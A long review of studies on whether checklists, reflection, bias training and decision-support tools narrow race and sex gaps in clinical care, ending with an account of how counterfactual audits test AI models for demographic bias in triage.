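Very few experiments test whether reasoning aids affect patient groups differently. The meta-analysis *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* pools diagnostic accuracy across all the patients described in the test cases. More broadly, *Evaluation of a Natural Language Processing Approach to Identify Diagnostic Errors* notes that few studies have linked diagnostic errors to disparities in care, although it cites a national study in which women having heart attacks were nearly twice as likely as men to get the wrong initial diagnosis.

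Sample size is part of the difficulty. If each clinician sees patients from only one group, a trial needs about 4,200 clinicians to detect a benefit that is 0.20 larger in one group than in the other. That is four times as many as it needs to detect an average effect of 0.20. The trials of checklists and deliberate reflection described so far were all far smaller.

Most experiments that compare patient groups concern treatment rather than diagnosis, and most test remedies other than reasoning aids. One, however, included a control group whose members did little more than reconsider their decisions.

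### The chest-pain experiment

Centola, Guilbeault and colleagues (2021), in *The reduction of race and gender bias in clinical treatment recommendations*, showed 840 practising clinicians a video of a patient with chest pain. Half saw a white man and half a Black woman. Both actors looked about 65, wore the same clothes and followed the same script, and both videos came with the same abnormal ECG. Each clinician estimated the patient's chance of a major cardiac event within 30 days (the best answer, from a standard risk score, was 16%) and then chose one of four responses.

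At first, clinicians sent the white man to the emergency department, as guidelines recommend, in 22% of responses and the Black woman in 14% (P = 0.02). They chose the least safe option, low-dose aspirin and a return visit in a week, in 29.9% of responses for the Black woman and 23.4% for the white man. Their risk estimates for the two patients did not differ detectably, so the gap apparently arose when they chose care, not when they judged risk.

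Everyone then watched the same video twice more, with two minutes to answer each time. Clinicians in the control group did this alone. The others were in anonymous networks of 40, where each person had four contacts. Before answering again, they saw the average of their contacts' risk estimates but not their contacts' treatment choices.

The table shows the change from the first to the last answer, in percentage points, for both patients combined. The emergency department row is calculated from the other three rows by subtraction.

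| Response | Standing under the guidelines | Thinking again alone | Seeing peers' estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-dose aspirin, return in a week | Unsafe undertreatment | −1.6 | −11.8 |
| Low-dose aspirin, stress test in two to three days | Undertreatment | −3.5 | +6.5 |
| Full-dose aspirin, emergency department | Recommended | +2.0 | +8.1 |
| Full-dose aspirin, urgent cardiac catheterisation | Overtreatment | +3.1 | −2.8 |

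When clinicians reconsidered the case on their own, the rate of recommended care rose by 3 percentage points for the Black woman and 1 point for the white man. Either change could easily be due to chance, and the gap between the patients was still statistically significant at the end (P = 0.04). The extra rounds mainly led more clinicians to choose an invasive procedure that the evidence did not yet justify.

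In the networks, the rate of recommended care for the Black woman rose from 14% to 27%. Judging from the combined figures for both patients, the white man's rate rose by only about 3 points. The final gap between them was not statistically significant (P = 0.22).

That last result does not prove that the networks treated the two patients equally. Centola and colleagues ran the experiment seven times and counted each run as one observation per patient, because clinicians in a network influence one another. The final comparison therefore has only 14 observations and could have missed a difference of several points. The same number of observations was enough to detect the gap among the controls, which is some evidence that the gap in the networks was smaller. The 13-point rise for the Black woman, compared with 3 points among the controls, is better evidence of narrowing than the P value of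 0.22.

### How seeing peers' estimates could narrow a gap

Centola and colleagues attribute the improvement to the way people revise their beliefs. If accurate clinicians barely change their estimates after seeing the peer average and inaccurate ones change theirs a lot, the next round's average will be closer to the truth. Accurate clinicians then have more influence, even though no one knows who they are. Clinicians with larger initial errors did make larger revisions (r = 0.66), which fits this account but is not very strong evidence for it. When the group average is roughly right, the people furthest from the truth are also furthest from the average, so the same pattern would appear if everyone moved partway towards the average.

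Clinicians whose estimates improved more were more likely to change their treatment decision to the recommended response, especially if they had first chosen the unsafe one. More of the Black woman's clinicians had first chosen the unsafe response, which on this account is why better estimates helped her more.

This explanation is incomplete. Clinicians' initial risk estimates were equally accurate for both patients, so bad estimates cannot have caused the original gap. The white man's treatment also had room to improve, since clinicians did not choose the recommended care for him in 78% of first answers. Perhaps seeing a number from colleagues led clinicians to base treatment on the risk and rely less on their impression of the patient, but the experiment did not test this.

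The experiment also did not test a structured reasoning aid. The control group had no checklist, and nobody asked them to list the findings against their first answer or to name an alternative, as deliberate reflection requires. Their failure to narrow the gap is evidence against relying on an unguided second look, but much weaker evidence against a procedure that tells people what to consider when they look again. Similarly, the Berlin students gained more from a list of diagnoses than from a prompt to write their own. In both experiments, people improved when they were given information but hardly changed when they were given only a chance to think.

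One actor played each patient, so race and sex changed together, along with every other difference between the two actors on film. Centola and colleagues acknowledge that more videos would have been better, and that their volunteers were probably younger and more academic than most American clinicians. They paid participants $30 only if their final answer was correct, and hospitals do not offer that incentive to reconsider. Another team later reused the videos to study clinicians working with GPT-4, but the peer-network result still concerns a single case.

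### Perspective-taking

Perspective-taking asks clinicians to imagine the patient's experience before deciding on treatment. Like a cognitive forcing strategy, it interrupts the decision, but it directs attention to the patient's suffering instead of the diagnosis. The rationale comes from experiments on empathy. *Racial differences in pain treatment and empathy in a Canadian sample* (Kaseweter, Drwecki and Prkachin, 2012) found that participants prescribed more pain treatment and felt more empathy for white patients than for Black patients, and that the difference in empathy statistically accounted for the effect of race on treatment.

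*New perspective diminishes racial bias in pain treatment* (Barncard, 2011) describes an earlier American experiment in which students and nurses watched the faces of real patients during painful shoulder tests, then assigned treatments such as medication and massage. The researchers asked half of them to spend a moment imagining how the pain affected the patient's life. This reduced the racial gap in treatment by 98% among the students and 55% among the nurses. Both groups made their decisions immediately afterwards, so the experiment did not show how long the effect lasts.

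In *A randomized controlled trial testing a virtual perspective-taking intervention*, Hirsh, Miller and colleagues (2019) had 436 residents and fellows (more senior trainees) treat virtual patients with chronic pain who varied by race and social class. Only doctors who showed a bias entered the trial. The intervention group received feedback on their own bias, interacted with virtual patients and watched videos about how pain affected the patients' lives. A week later, they had 85% lower odds than the controls of showing a bias against Black patients, and 76% lower odds for patients of low socioeconomic status.

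Reductions in odds look larger than reductions in the share of doctors affected, though here both are large. If half the doctors in the control group still showed each bias at follow-up, about 13% of those in the intervention group would show the race bias and about 19% the class bias.

It is unclear how much of this came from perspective-taking. Doctors learned from the feedback which bias the researchers had found, so a week later they could probably guess the purpose of the second set of patients. Doctors who correct a known bias in a test may not do so on a busy ward. The trial also cannot separate the effect of the feedback from that of the videos or the simulated conversations, because the intervention group received all of them.

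Reducing bias in individual doctors may not narrow the average gap between patient groups. In *The Unique and Interactive Effects of Patient Race, Patient Socioeconomic Status*, Anastas, Miller and colleagues (2020) studied 436 residents and fellows treating 12 simulated patients with back pain. On average, the doctors were more likely to recommend opioids to Black patients than to white patients, and to poorer patients than to richer ones. If an intervention corrected only the doctors who gave Black patients fewer opioids, the average racial gap would grow. Whether this would be fairer depends on whether the extra opioids were good care, which can't be determined from prescribing rates alone.

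Other trials of perspective-taking have found less of an effect. In *Effect of a perspective-taking intervention on the consideration of pain assessment* (Wandner, Torres and colleagues, 2015), 96 participants with an average age of 20.6 either read a paragraph asking them to imagine the patient's feelings or waited two minutes. Both groups then rated pain higher and became more willing to give opioids, with no significant difference between them. Individual decisions showed hints of an effect, as the number of people whose pain ratings depended on the patient's race rose from two to six in the waiting group and fell from three to two in the perspective-taking group. These counts are so small that one or two people could have produced the pattern.

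*Initial evaluation of an intervention to address provider implicit bias* describes a pilot trial among clinicians who treat children with sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder that causes severe pain. The training combined perspective-taking with individuation, which means attending to a patient's particular features instead of group membership. Three months later, the 17 clinicians who had taken the training did not differ significantly from the 19 who had not, on measures of bias or in their ratings of virtual patients. However, the patient's race had no detectable effect on those ratings to begin with, so the trial cannot show whether the training narrows racial gaps in treatment decisions.

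### Training on implicit bias

Hospitals and medical schools have invested much more in implicit-bias training, which teaches clinicians about attitudes and stereotypes they hold without being fully aware of them. *The nature and validity of implicit bias training for health care providers* (Hagiwara, Duffy and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 77 studies of this training. Only seven were randomised, and three of those found a significant change in attitudes or behaviour. Five of the 77 measured what clinicians did, and none measured patient outcomes.

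Grammoustianou, Maccarone and colleagues (2025) used wider criteria in *Tackling healthcare providers bias*, including training in cultural competence but excluding students. They reviewed 110 studies, 21 of them randomised. Of the 103 that they could assess for efficacy, 75.7% reported positive results, but most outcomes came from questionnaires about attitudes, knowledge or skills. Thirty-eight studies assessed clinicians' behaviour and seven assessed patient outcomes. The reviewers judged many studies to be at high risk of bias in the statistical sense.

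Better scores on a bias test may not lead to fairer treatment. Hagiwara and colleagues distinguish implicit prejudice, a negative feeling towards a group, from implicit stereotyping, a belief about what its members are like. Earlier reviews consistently linked clinicians' implicit prejudice to worse communication with patients but found little evidence of a link to treatment recommendations. A course that reduced prejudice might therefore improve communication without changing treatment recommendations. About two-thirds of the training programmes did not specify whether they were meant to change prejudice or stereotyping.

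Many programmes also gave people too little of the repeated practice they need to replace a habit. The average programme lasted just under six hours, and more than half took place on a single day. *COmmuNity-engaged SimULation Training for Blood Pressure Control (CONSULT-BP)* describes a more demanding trial, in which clinicians rehearse with racially and ethnically diverse simulated patients. Its main aim is to improve the outcomes of real patients with high blood pressure.

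### Giving clinicians structured information

Some disparities might arise because clinicians lack facts about a patient and rely instead on assumptions about the patient's group. Economists call this statistical discrimination. If it explains a gap, giving clinicians the missing facts in a standard form should narrow that gap.

*Patient Preference and Risk Assessment in Opioid Prescribing Disparities* (2021) tests this idea with real patients in acute pain, using data from a randomised trial. Clinicians in one arm received each patient's treatment preference and their score on a tool that estimates the risk of opioid misuse. Black and white patients got the treatment they preferred about equally often overall, but Black patients were less likely than similar white patients to go home with an opioid prescription, whether or not they wanted opioids.

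The extra information did not reduce these disparities. Among patients who did not prefer opioids, the difference between white and Black patients appeared only in the arm where clinicians had the information. *Patient Preference and Risk Assessment in Opioid Prescribing Disparities* suggests that a low risk score may have reassured clinicians more readily when the patient was white. Most patients had low scores, so this could have happened often.

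The result comes from a secondary analysis, and a gap that is statistically significant in one arm but not the other may not differ in size between them. Still, it illustrates a weakness of any aid that informs a decision without constraining it, which is that clinicians can weigh the same score differently for different patients. Mandatory order checklists leave less room for such differences.

### Whether a distracted doctor is a less fair one

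The hope that reflection will narrow gaps between patient groups relies on dual-process theory. According to this theory, stereotypes work through fast, automatic thinking, so a doctor with attention to spare should be able to notice and override them. Researchers can test part of this by giving some doctors a second task while they make decisions and checking whether their treatment of different groups diverges.

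Anastas, Wu and colleagues, in *The impact of patient race, patient socioeconomic status, and cognitive load* (2024), asked 120 residents and fellows to treat 12 simulated patients with back pain, with at most two and a half minutes per patient. For half the doctors, the screen locked after 30 seconds and showed a nurse's question about another patient's blood pressure medicine, the kind of interruption that is common in real clinics. The doctor had to work out the equivalent dose of a different drug before continuing.

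Patient race had no significant effect on treatment, with or without the interruptions. Uninterrupted doctors tended to recommend more treatments for richer patients, whereas interrupted doctors tended to recommend more for poorer ones. The interaction between social class and interruption fell just short of significance (P = 0.05), and neither tendency was significant alone. If the pattern is real, it does not fit the prediction that distraction harms disadvantaged patients, at least as measured by the number of treatments.

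An earlier experiment that Anastas and colleagues discuss did find an effect of race, but it differed between male and female physicians. Under a heavy cognitive load, which involved memorising patterns of dots, male physicians were more likely to recommend opioids to white patients than to Black patients. Under a light load, the difference reversed. Female physicians were more likely to recommend opioids to Black patients under both loads. So the heavy load changed the men's decisions in the predicted direction, but the light load did not make them treat the two groups alike.

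Anastas and colleagues know of only these two experiments on cognitive load and racial differences in pain treatment. Their own had limited power, with a calculated 67% chance of detecting an interaction as large as the one they saw for class. Its interruptions also raised doctors' ratings of their mental workload only from 45 to 51 on a 100-point scale. The dot task in the other experiment may have been more demanding, which would help explain why only that experiment found a racial difference.

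Neither experiment shows what happens when doctors have ample time. Both of Anastas's groups worked against the same countdown, so the experiment tested the effect of interrupting doctors who were already hurried. The control group in the chest-pain experiment is closer to a test of slower thinking, and the gap in that group persisted through two further rounds.

### Why some experiments find no bias

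Vignette studies often find no difference between patient groups, or one that favours the disadvantaged group, even where medical records show the opposite. *Association of Patient Race and Ethnicity With Differences in Opioid Prescribing* compares older patients with new low back pain who had the same primary care physicians. The physicians prescribed opioids to 11.5% of white patients, 10.5% of Hispanic patients, 9.9% of Black patients and 8.8% of Asian or Pacific Islander patients. In the simulations by Anastas, Miller and colleagues, doctors recommended opioids more often to Black patients.

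One reason may be that doctors can tell what a simulation is about. Someone who treats 12 patients with nearly identical back pain but different skin colours may well guess, whereas each clinician in the chest-pain experiment saw only one patient and had nothing to compare. Anastas, Wu and colleagues began collecting data in April 2021, less than a year after the murder of George Floyd drew attention to racial injustice. Their participants were young doctors who had probably learned about disparities in medical school. The doctors' scores on a scale of socially desirable responding did not predict their treatment decisions, but its questions are about everyday manners and might miss a specific wish not to appear racist.

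An average across physicians can also show equal treatment of two patient groups when most of the physicians favor one group or the other. *Is physician implicit bias associated with differences in care by patient race* reports a field experiment in which Black and white actors played patients with pain from metastatic cancer. Physicians also took an Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair groups with good or bad words. Those with stronger pro-white scores tended to renew opioid prescriptions more often for white patients, and those with weaker scores tended to renew them more often for Black patients. The relationship between score and prescribing differed significantly between Black and white patients (P = 0.029), although it was not significant for either group by itself.

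This finding is hard to reconcile with the reviews that found little connection between implicit prejudice and treatment. The test may matter for some decisions and not others, or the result may be due to chance. Stereotypes can also affect care without changing the decision that researchers record. *Unconscious Bias among Health Professionals* describes a vignette study in which a patient's weight and sex made no difference to treatment decisions, but general practitioners expected obese men to be less compliant and would not recommend that male patients keep a headache diary.

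Finally, gaps that matter across a health system can be too small for an experiment to detect. The difference in opioid prescribing between white and Black patients with back pain was about 1.5 percentage points. An experiment would need more than 6,000 independent decisions per group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The cognitive-load experiment had 720 per group, and these were not fully independent because only 120 doctors made them. A trial of a remedy that halved such a gap would need many times more than 6,000 per group.

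## Hospital records before and after structured tools

Hospital records describe decisions about real patients, and a database may cover enough of them to reveal unequal outcomes that experiments miss. But hospitals choose when and where to introduce a tool, so a change in the records afterward may have other causes.

### Who gets a wrong or late diagnosis

Many researchers look for diagnostic errors in hospital records by working backwards from a later diagnosis. In *Missed diagnosis of stroke in the emergency department*, Newman-Toker, Moy and colleagues (2014) started with adults admitted for stroke in nine US states, then searched for those an emergency department had treated and sent home in the previous 30 days. If the earlier diagnosis was a harmless headache or dizziness, the doctors had probably missed a stroke. This method can be used on a large scale, but it finds only patients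 who returned to hospital.

Studies of appendicitis have found gaps by race. *Disparities in Diagnostic Timeliness and Outcomes of Pediatric Appendicitis* covers 93,136 children in 997 emergency departments. Diagnosis was delayed for 5.0% of Black children, 4.4% of Hispanic children and 3.3% of white children. After adjustment for other factors, the odds of delay were 1.27 times as high for Black children as for white children, and 1.15 times as high for Hispanic children. Complications were about twice as common after a delay (40.0% versus 20.3%).

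*Appendicitis Hospitalization Care Costs Among Patients With Delayed Diagnosis of Appendicitis* reports delayed diagnoses for 3.9% of Black patients, 2.6% of white patients, and 2.5% of Hispanic patients. The rates calculated from its counts are 3.3% for female patients and 2.0% for male patients. More than two in five of the patients with a delay had first gone to a different hospital from the one that removed their appendix, so a hospital that audited only its own records would have missed them.

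*Evaluation of a Natural Language Processing Approach to Identify Diagnostic Errors* cites a systematic review of emergency departments in which female sex and non-white race were often associated with a higher risk of error. In the Swiss inpatient cohort, where 15% of patients had a diagnostic error, Marx and colleagues found no clear difference by sex. Their estimate of the odds for women ranged from 0.60 to 2.06 times the odds for men, which is compatible with a large gap in either direction. Their five predictors did not include race or language.

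In that study, errors occurred in 21% of patients with a neurocognitive or psychiatric disorder (30 of 145), compared with 11% of the others (22 of 202). After adjustment for age, the association remained significant for psychiatric disorders but not for neurocognitive ones. *Diagnostic inequalities relating to physical healthcare among people with mental health conditions*, a 2025 systematic review, included 15 studies of likely diagnostic error, 14 of which also found some evidence of higher risk. Only one of the 15 confirmed the errors through an independent review.

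Language barriers affect the information doctors use to make a diagnosis. In one trauma centre, children whose families faced a language barrier had about half the odds of getting adequate X-rays (odds ratio 0.53), according to *Language barriers in acute care in pediatric traumatology*. Doctors ordered about as many X-rays for them as for other children, so the problem seems to have been choosing the right ones. Staff later corrected or added to the diagnosis for four of these children and one child in the comparison group, too few for a firm conclusion. *Understanding how language barriers in the paediatric emergency care setting influences safety* reports that staff in Australian emergency departments documented an interpreter in one of 78 visits. A checklist can prompt a doctor to ask about previous illnesses, but this helps little if the doctor and the parent cannot understand each other.

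Differences in testing are harder to interpret. Ellenbogen, Weygandt and colleagues (2024), in *Race and Ethnicity and Diagnostic Testing for Common Conditions*, examined 3.7 million emergency visits that ended in discharge with a diagnosis such as chest pain or fainting. Black patients had lower odds of receiving related tests than white patients. This could mean that doctors tested Black patients too little or, as the researchers suggest, that doctors tested white patients too much.

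The records can also have a patient's race wrong. Freed, Bogan and colleagues (2024), in *Error Rates in Race and Ethnicity Designation Across Large Pediatric Health Systems*, compared children's records with their parents' answers in three health systems and found exact matches in only 41% to 78% of cases. Mistakes unrelated to care make gaps between groups look smaller. If a fifth of the patients recorded in each of two groups belong to the other, a true gap of 10 points will appear as 6.

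### The Johns Hopkins checklist

The best-known evidence that a structured tool can close a gap comes from Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore and concerns preventing blood clots rather than diagnosing disease. Hospital patients are prone to clots in the legs and lungs. Blood thinners or compression devices lower the risk, but some patients should not have blood thinners, for example because they are bleeding. In 2005, an audit of the surgical services found that only 33% of 322 patients had prevention orders that followed the guidelines.

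The hospital first tried paper forms, and a later sample of surgical patients showed a rate of 62%. The forms were hard to make compulsory, so the team built checklists into the software doctors use to admit patients. The doctor has to complete one checklist of risk factors for clots and another of reasons to avoid blood thinners. The software then recommends a treatment.

In *Eliminating healthcare disparities via mandatory clinical decision support*, Lau, Haider and colleagues (2015) compared prescribing before and after the change for 1,599 trauma patients and 1,942 medical patients. The table gives the share prescribed best-practice prevention. The figures by sex come from *Top ways to curtail gender bias in healthcare*, for which Appold (2017) interviewed Elliott Haut, a surgeon on the team.

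| Service | Groups | Before | After | Gap before (points) | Gap after (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trauma | Black / white | 70.1% / 56.6% | 84.5% / 85.5% | 13.5 | −1.0 |
| Medicine | Black / white | 69.5% / 61.7% | 91.8% / 88.0% | 7.8 | 3.8 |
| Trauma | Men / women | 69% / 55% | 85% / 82% | 14 | 3 |

Black patients had the higher rates at the start. *The Johns Hopkins Venous Thromboembolism Collaborative* (2016), the team's own history of the project, says so. The checklist therefore narrowed a racial gap in which white patients got worse care. Baltimore may not be unusual. Zebley, Estroff and colleagues (2023) found in *Racial Disparities in Administration of Venous Thromboembolism Prophylaxis After Severe Traumatic Injuries* that Black patients were 4% more likely than white patients to receive clot prevention, while American Indian patients were 8% less likely.

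The Hopkins result is therefore evidence that standard steps make care more uniform, but weak evidence that they protect the racial groups that hospitals usually treat worse. The gap by sex is more relevant to whether these steps help groups that receive worse care, because women started well behind men and nearly caught up. Haut told Appold that the team did not know why women had been behind.

Lau and colleagues describe the gap as "eliminated", which fits the trauma service better than the medical one. On the medical service, the gap after the change was no longer statistically significant (P = 0.082), but it was still about half its original size. The published P values imply a 95% confidence interval for the change that runs from a gap about 4 points wider to one about 12 points narrower. Far fewer medical patients in both groups went without the right prevention after the checklist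 was introduced, but the relative gap widened. White patients were 1.26 times as likely as Black patients to go without it before the checklist (38.3% against 30.5%) and 1.46 times as likely afterwards (12.0% against 8.2%).

Potentially preventable clots fell from 1% to 0.17% of trauma patients and from 1.1% to zero on the medical service. This is partly because the team counted a clot as preventable only if the patient had received suboptimal prevention, so better prescribing reduces the count even if just as many patients get clots. Among trauma patients, the fall in symptomatic clots overall was not statistically significant.

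Doctors also differed in their ordering when a checklist was compulsory. Of 75 trauma residents, 42 ordered the right preventive treatment for every patient and seven ordered it for none. When the hospital began sending surgical residents individual scorecards, the share of patients with the right order rose from 89.4% to 95.4%.

Patients did not receive 12% of more than 100,000 ordered doses, most often because they or their families refused. *Using electronic health record system triggers to target delivery* (Owodunni, Haut and colleagues, 2020) studied a remedy in which a missed dose sent an alert to a nurse educator, who visited the ward and talked to patients who had refused. Four hospital units had the educator, and 12 others served as the comparison group. White patients missed more doses than Black patients at the start. Relative to the comparison units, the odds of a missed dose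 fell by similar amounts for both groups, 39% for Black patients and 43% for white patients. Unlike the checklist study, this one had a concurrent comparison group.

### Voluntary and compulsory versions in Michigan

University of Michigan Health switched a similar checklist between voluntary and mandatory use. Bahl, Moote and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Clinical Decision Support with Mandatory versus Voluntary Venous Thromboembolism Risk*, followed 223,405 inpatients through four periods. The clot rates below are adjusted for length of stay, surgery and transfers.

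| Period began | Checklist | Patients with a completed checklist | Clots in hospital | Clots within 90 days of discharge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2008 | Voluntary | 42.4% | 0.55% | 0.56% |
| August 2009 | Compulsory | 91.5% | 0.33% | 0.59% |
| June 2014 | Voluntary | 91.5% | 0.41% | 0.72% |
| August 2015 | Compulsory | 97.7% | 0.27% | 0.80% |

The share of patients prescribed the recommended prevention jumped by 10.6 percentage points when the checklist became compulsory in 2009, and dropped by 11.2 points when it became voluntary again in 2014. The reversal is stronger evidence than a single before-and-after comparison, because a steady improvement in care would not have reversed when the rule changed. Making the checklist compulsory again in 2015 had almost no immediate effect (0.2 points), because prescribing had already been recovering.

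Making the checklist optional probably doesn't fully explain the drop in 2014. Doctors completed the checklist for 91.5% of patients both before and after that change, so they must have followed its advice less often. The hospital installed a new record system at the same time. The earlier compulsory version had also made the recommended treatment the default, so doctors had to opt out if they didn't want it.

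Bahl and colleagues did not include race or sex in their models of clot rates, so their results concern compulsory use of the checklist rather than equity. They also compared the risk level from each doctor's checklist with the level calculated from other hospital data, and the two matched for only 46% to 56% of patients. When they differed, the doctor's level was usually lower. The study counted an order as correct if it fitted the doctor's level. If doctors understated the risk more often for one group, a hospital using that measure could report equal compliance even though that group got less protection.

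### Aspirin, blood pressure and amputations

At Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles, a prompt added to the electronic records closed a gap in which clinicians recommended low-dose aspirin to Black patients less often than to other patients. Low-dose aspirin helps prevent pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy. Wong, Johnson and colleagues, in the conference collection *Oral Concurrent Session 1* (2025), compared 677 patients from the winter of 2019–20, before the prompt was added, with 649 from the winter of 2023–24, after it was added. The share of patients who were recommended aspirin rose from 10.4% to 82.1% among Black patients and from 26.5% to 77.6% among other patients.

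The improvement is too large to dismiss, but the prompt may not have caused all of it. The prompt appeared for only 40% of the patients who met the criteria, and recommendations also increased among the rest. Wong and colleagues suggest that clinicians had learned from it. But four years had passed, and in 2021 the US Preventive Services Task Force had reissued its advice to use aspirin in high-risk pregnancies. The final comparison is also imprecise, since its P value of 0.54 implies a confidence interval from about 10 points behind to about 19 points ahead for Black patients. Rates of high blood pressure disorders and other outcomes for mothers and babies did not change.

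Roberts, Marino and colleagues (2023), in *Differences in Use of Clinical Decision Support Tools*, studied 576 small American primary care practices at a single point in time. On average, 68.1% of white patients with high blood pressure had it under control, compared with 62.9% of Black patients. Men were more likely than women to get recommended aspirin and cholesterol treatment, by about 4 percentage points each. These gaps were not reliably smaller in practices with electronic prompts, patient registries or standing orders, which let staff carry out set tasks without asking a doctor.

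Those estimates are too imprecise to show that the tools have no effect. Prompts or standing orders for prevention were associated with a racial gap in blood pressure control that was 3.3 points smaller, and those for managing chronic disease with a gap that was 3.5 points larger. Neither result was statistically significant, but either effect would be large compared with the average gap of 5.2 points. Roberts and colleagues also had no information on how practices used the tools, so they counted prompts that everybody ignored the same as prompts that everybody followed. Blood pressure control is also harder to achieve than a prescription, because patients have to obtain the drugs, take them for years and come back for checks.

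*The Role of Decision Support Systems in Attenuating Racial Biases*, a study by Ganju and colleagues of amputations among people with diabetes, has a stronger design. It uses a difference-in-differences analysis, which compares the change at hospitals that adopt a tool with the change over the same period at hospitals that have not, so a trend that affects all hospitals equally cancels out. According to the health economist Kosali Simon's summary of the results from California, Florida and Maryland, amputations fell by 4% for Black patients and did not change for white patients, which cut the gap by more than half.

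Ganju and colleagues attribute the change to protocols that sent patients to the right specialists, not to fairer decisions by individual doctors. Referral is a promising target for a structured tool because a hospital can write rules for which specialist a patient should see. The Boston hospital group Mass General Brigham has a prompt for a similar decision. In its records from 2008 to 2017, 66.6% of white patients with heart failure went to the cardiology service, compared with 53.1% of Black patients. The prompt reminds doctors of this inequity and suggests cardiology unless the patient has a clinical reason to go elsewhere.

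### What else could explain the results

A before-and-after study cannot separate the tool's effect from the effects of other changes during the same period. At Hopkins, those changes could include publicity around a long campaign against clots, new staff or a different mix of patients. They may affect the two groups differently, so they can narrow the gap between groups as well as raise the average.

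Gaps also tend to shrink after someone notices them, because people are more likely to notice a gap in a year when chance has made it unusually wide. The next measurement will probably be closer to normal whatever the hospital does. This could account for part of the fall, since Haut told Appold that the team had noticed a disparity before beginning its study.

High overall rates limit how large a gap can be. If two groups are the same size and 95% of patients overall get the right treatment, the groups' rates can differ by at most 10 points, with one at 100% and the other at 90%. A tool can therefore narrow a gap by getting nearly everyone treated correctly, without making any doctor less biased. That is still a good way to narrow the gap for patients, but it gives no reason to expect the same narrowing from a tool that raises accuracy from 50% to 55%.

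Cross-sectional studies like that of Roberts and colleagues also can't establish whether the prompts or the gaps came first. Practices with wide gaps may have adopted prompts to narrow them, which would hide a real benefit. Better-funded practices may have both prompts and smaller gaps, which would make prompts look helpful even if they had no effect. A hospital could avoid most of these problems by introducing a tool ward by ward in random order and reporting each group's results throughout.

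### Why clot prevention is easier than diagnosis

Clot prevention suits a compulsory checklist because every admitted patient needs the same assessment, and admission is an obvious time to require it. The steps are known in advance, as they are for reading an ECG. Once the doctor has entered the risk factors, the software can make a recommendation, and the hospital can check the same day whether the doctor followed it.

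Diagnosis has no equivalent starting point, because someone has to suspect a problem before the right checklist can appear. In the invented case of the breathless woman, the triage note mentioned only anxiety and panic attacks, so a clot checklist triggered by the word "breathlessness" would not open. Even if it opened, the hospital might not learn the correct diagnosis for weeks, or might never learn it if she went elsewhere.

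The little direct evidence on open-ended diagnosis is less encouraging. Marx and colleagues cite a cluster-randomised trial of software that listed possible diagnoses for emergency patients, which found no improvement in diagnostic quality. The success of compulsory prescribing checklists therefore supports trying structured tools where the criteria are clear, such as who should get an ECG within ten minutes, but it is much weaker evidence that such tools would make diagnosis fairer in general.

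### When the standard tool carries the inequity

Standardisation makes care more uniform, but if the standard is unfair, it spreads the unfairness to every patient. In some clinical formulas, the unfairness came from the explicit use of race. Laboratories estimate kidney function from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. A widely used 2009 equation multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black, because Black participants in the underlying studies had higher creatinine on average at the same measured kidney function.

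The multiplier made Black patients' kidneys look healthier. In the United States, adults can start accumulating waiting time for a kidney transplant once their estimated function falls to 20. A Black patient with a reported value of 22.5 would not have qualified, although the same blood test without the multiplier gives 19.4. Doctors who had no prejudice and followed the formula correctly would still have delayed the start of that patient's waiting time.

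In 2021, a task force of the two main American kidney organisations recommended a new equation that does not include race. From January 2023, the national transplant network required hospitals to identify Black candidates who had lost waiting time because of the old formula and to restore that time. More than 14,000 people had gained waiting time by the spring of 2024. Lung-function tests have changed in a similar way. Software used a lower normal range for Black patients' lung size, so it could classify damaged lungs as normal. In 2023, the American Thoracic Society recommended reference values that do not depend on race.

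The kidney estimate still has errors after the removal of race. Inker, Eneanya and colleagues (2021), in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race*, compared the old and new equations with direct measurements. The old equation overestimated Black patients' kidney function by a median of 3.7 units, and the new equation underestimates it by 3.6. For other patients, the overestimate grew from 0.5 to 3.9. Underestimating Black patients' kidney function favours earlier specialist care, but it could also lead doctors to prescribe too low a dose of drugs that the kidneys clear. Some race terms increase Black patients' access to care. For example, American guidance on aspirin in pregnancy counts being Black as a risk factor because of social disadvantage, not biology, which makes more Black women eligible.

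An algorithm can also reproduce an inequity without using race. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a commercial tool that health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as more nursing support and appointments. The developers wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but they trained the algorithm to predict future medical costs.

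Costs are a poor proxy for need when access to care is unequal. Black patients in the study cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so a check of those predictions would have found little wrong. But at the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Black patients made up 17.7% of those above that score, but would have made up 46.5% if the tool had selected equally sick patients from both groups.

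The algorithm did not use race, so removing race from its inputs could not have reduced the bias. Obermeyer and colleagues worked with the manufacturer, which confirmed the problem in its own data on 3.7 million patients. Together they trained a new version to predict a combination of health and cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%. They could find the bias only because they had records of patients' illnesses as well as their costs. A hospital that stored only the scores and enrolment decisions would have seen patients with the same score treated alike.

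## Tests that change only the patient's details in AI prompts

A counterfactual audit tests whether an AI model gives a different answer when only a patient's demographic details change. Researchers send the model the same case twice, for example describing the patient once as a woman and once as a man. Because the rest of the case stays fixed, a difference in the answers cannot come from differences in illness, hospital or year, which complicate studies of hospital records.

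### How the audit works

To test the model on the invented woman with a blood clot in her lungs, an auditor copies her notes, changes "46-year-old woman" to "46-year-old man" and leaves the pulse, oxygen saturation and triage note unchanged. The model then assigns each version a triage level. American emergency departments usually use the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (needs immediate life-saving treatment) to 5 (least urgent).

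If the two levels differ, the pair counts as a flip, and the flip rate is the share of pairs that flip. A single flip proves little, because language models can give different answers to the same prompt. The auditor therefore also resends unchanged prompts and measures how often the answer changes, a rate called the noise floor.

The direction of the flips matters as much as their number. Among n pairs, let w be the number in which the woman gets the less urgent level and m the number in which the man does. Then:

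flip rate = (w + m) ÷ n

net difference = (w − m) ÷ n

Random variation adds about equally to w and m, so it raises the flip rate but tends to cancel out of the net difference. Here are two invented models, each tested on 1,000 pairs:

| Model | Woman less urgent | Man less urgent | Flip rate | Net difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 101 | 99 | 20% | 0.2 points |
| Y | 30 | 0 | 3% | 3.0 points |

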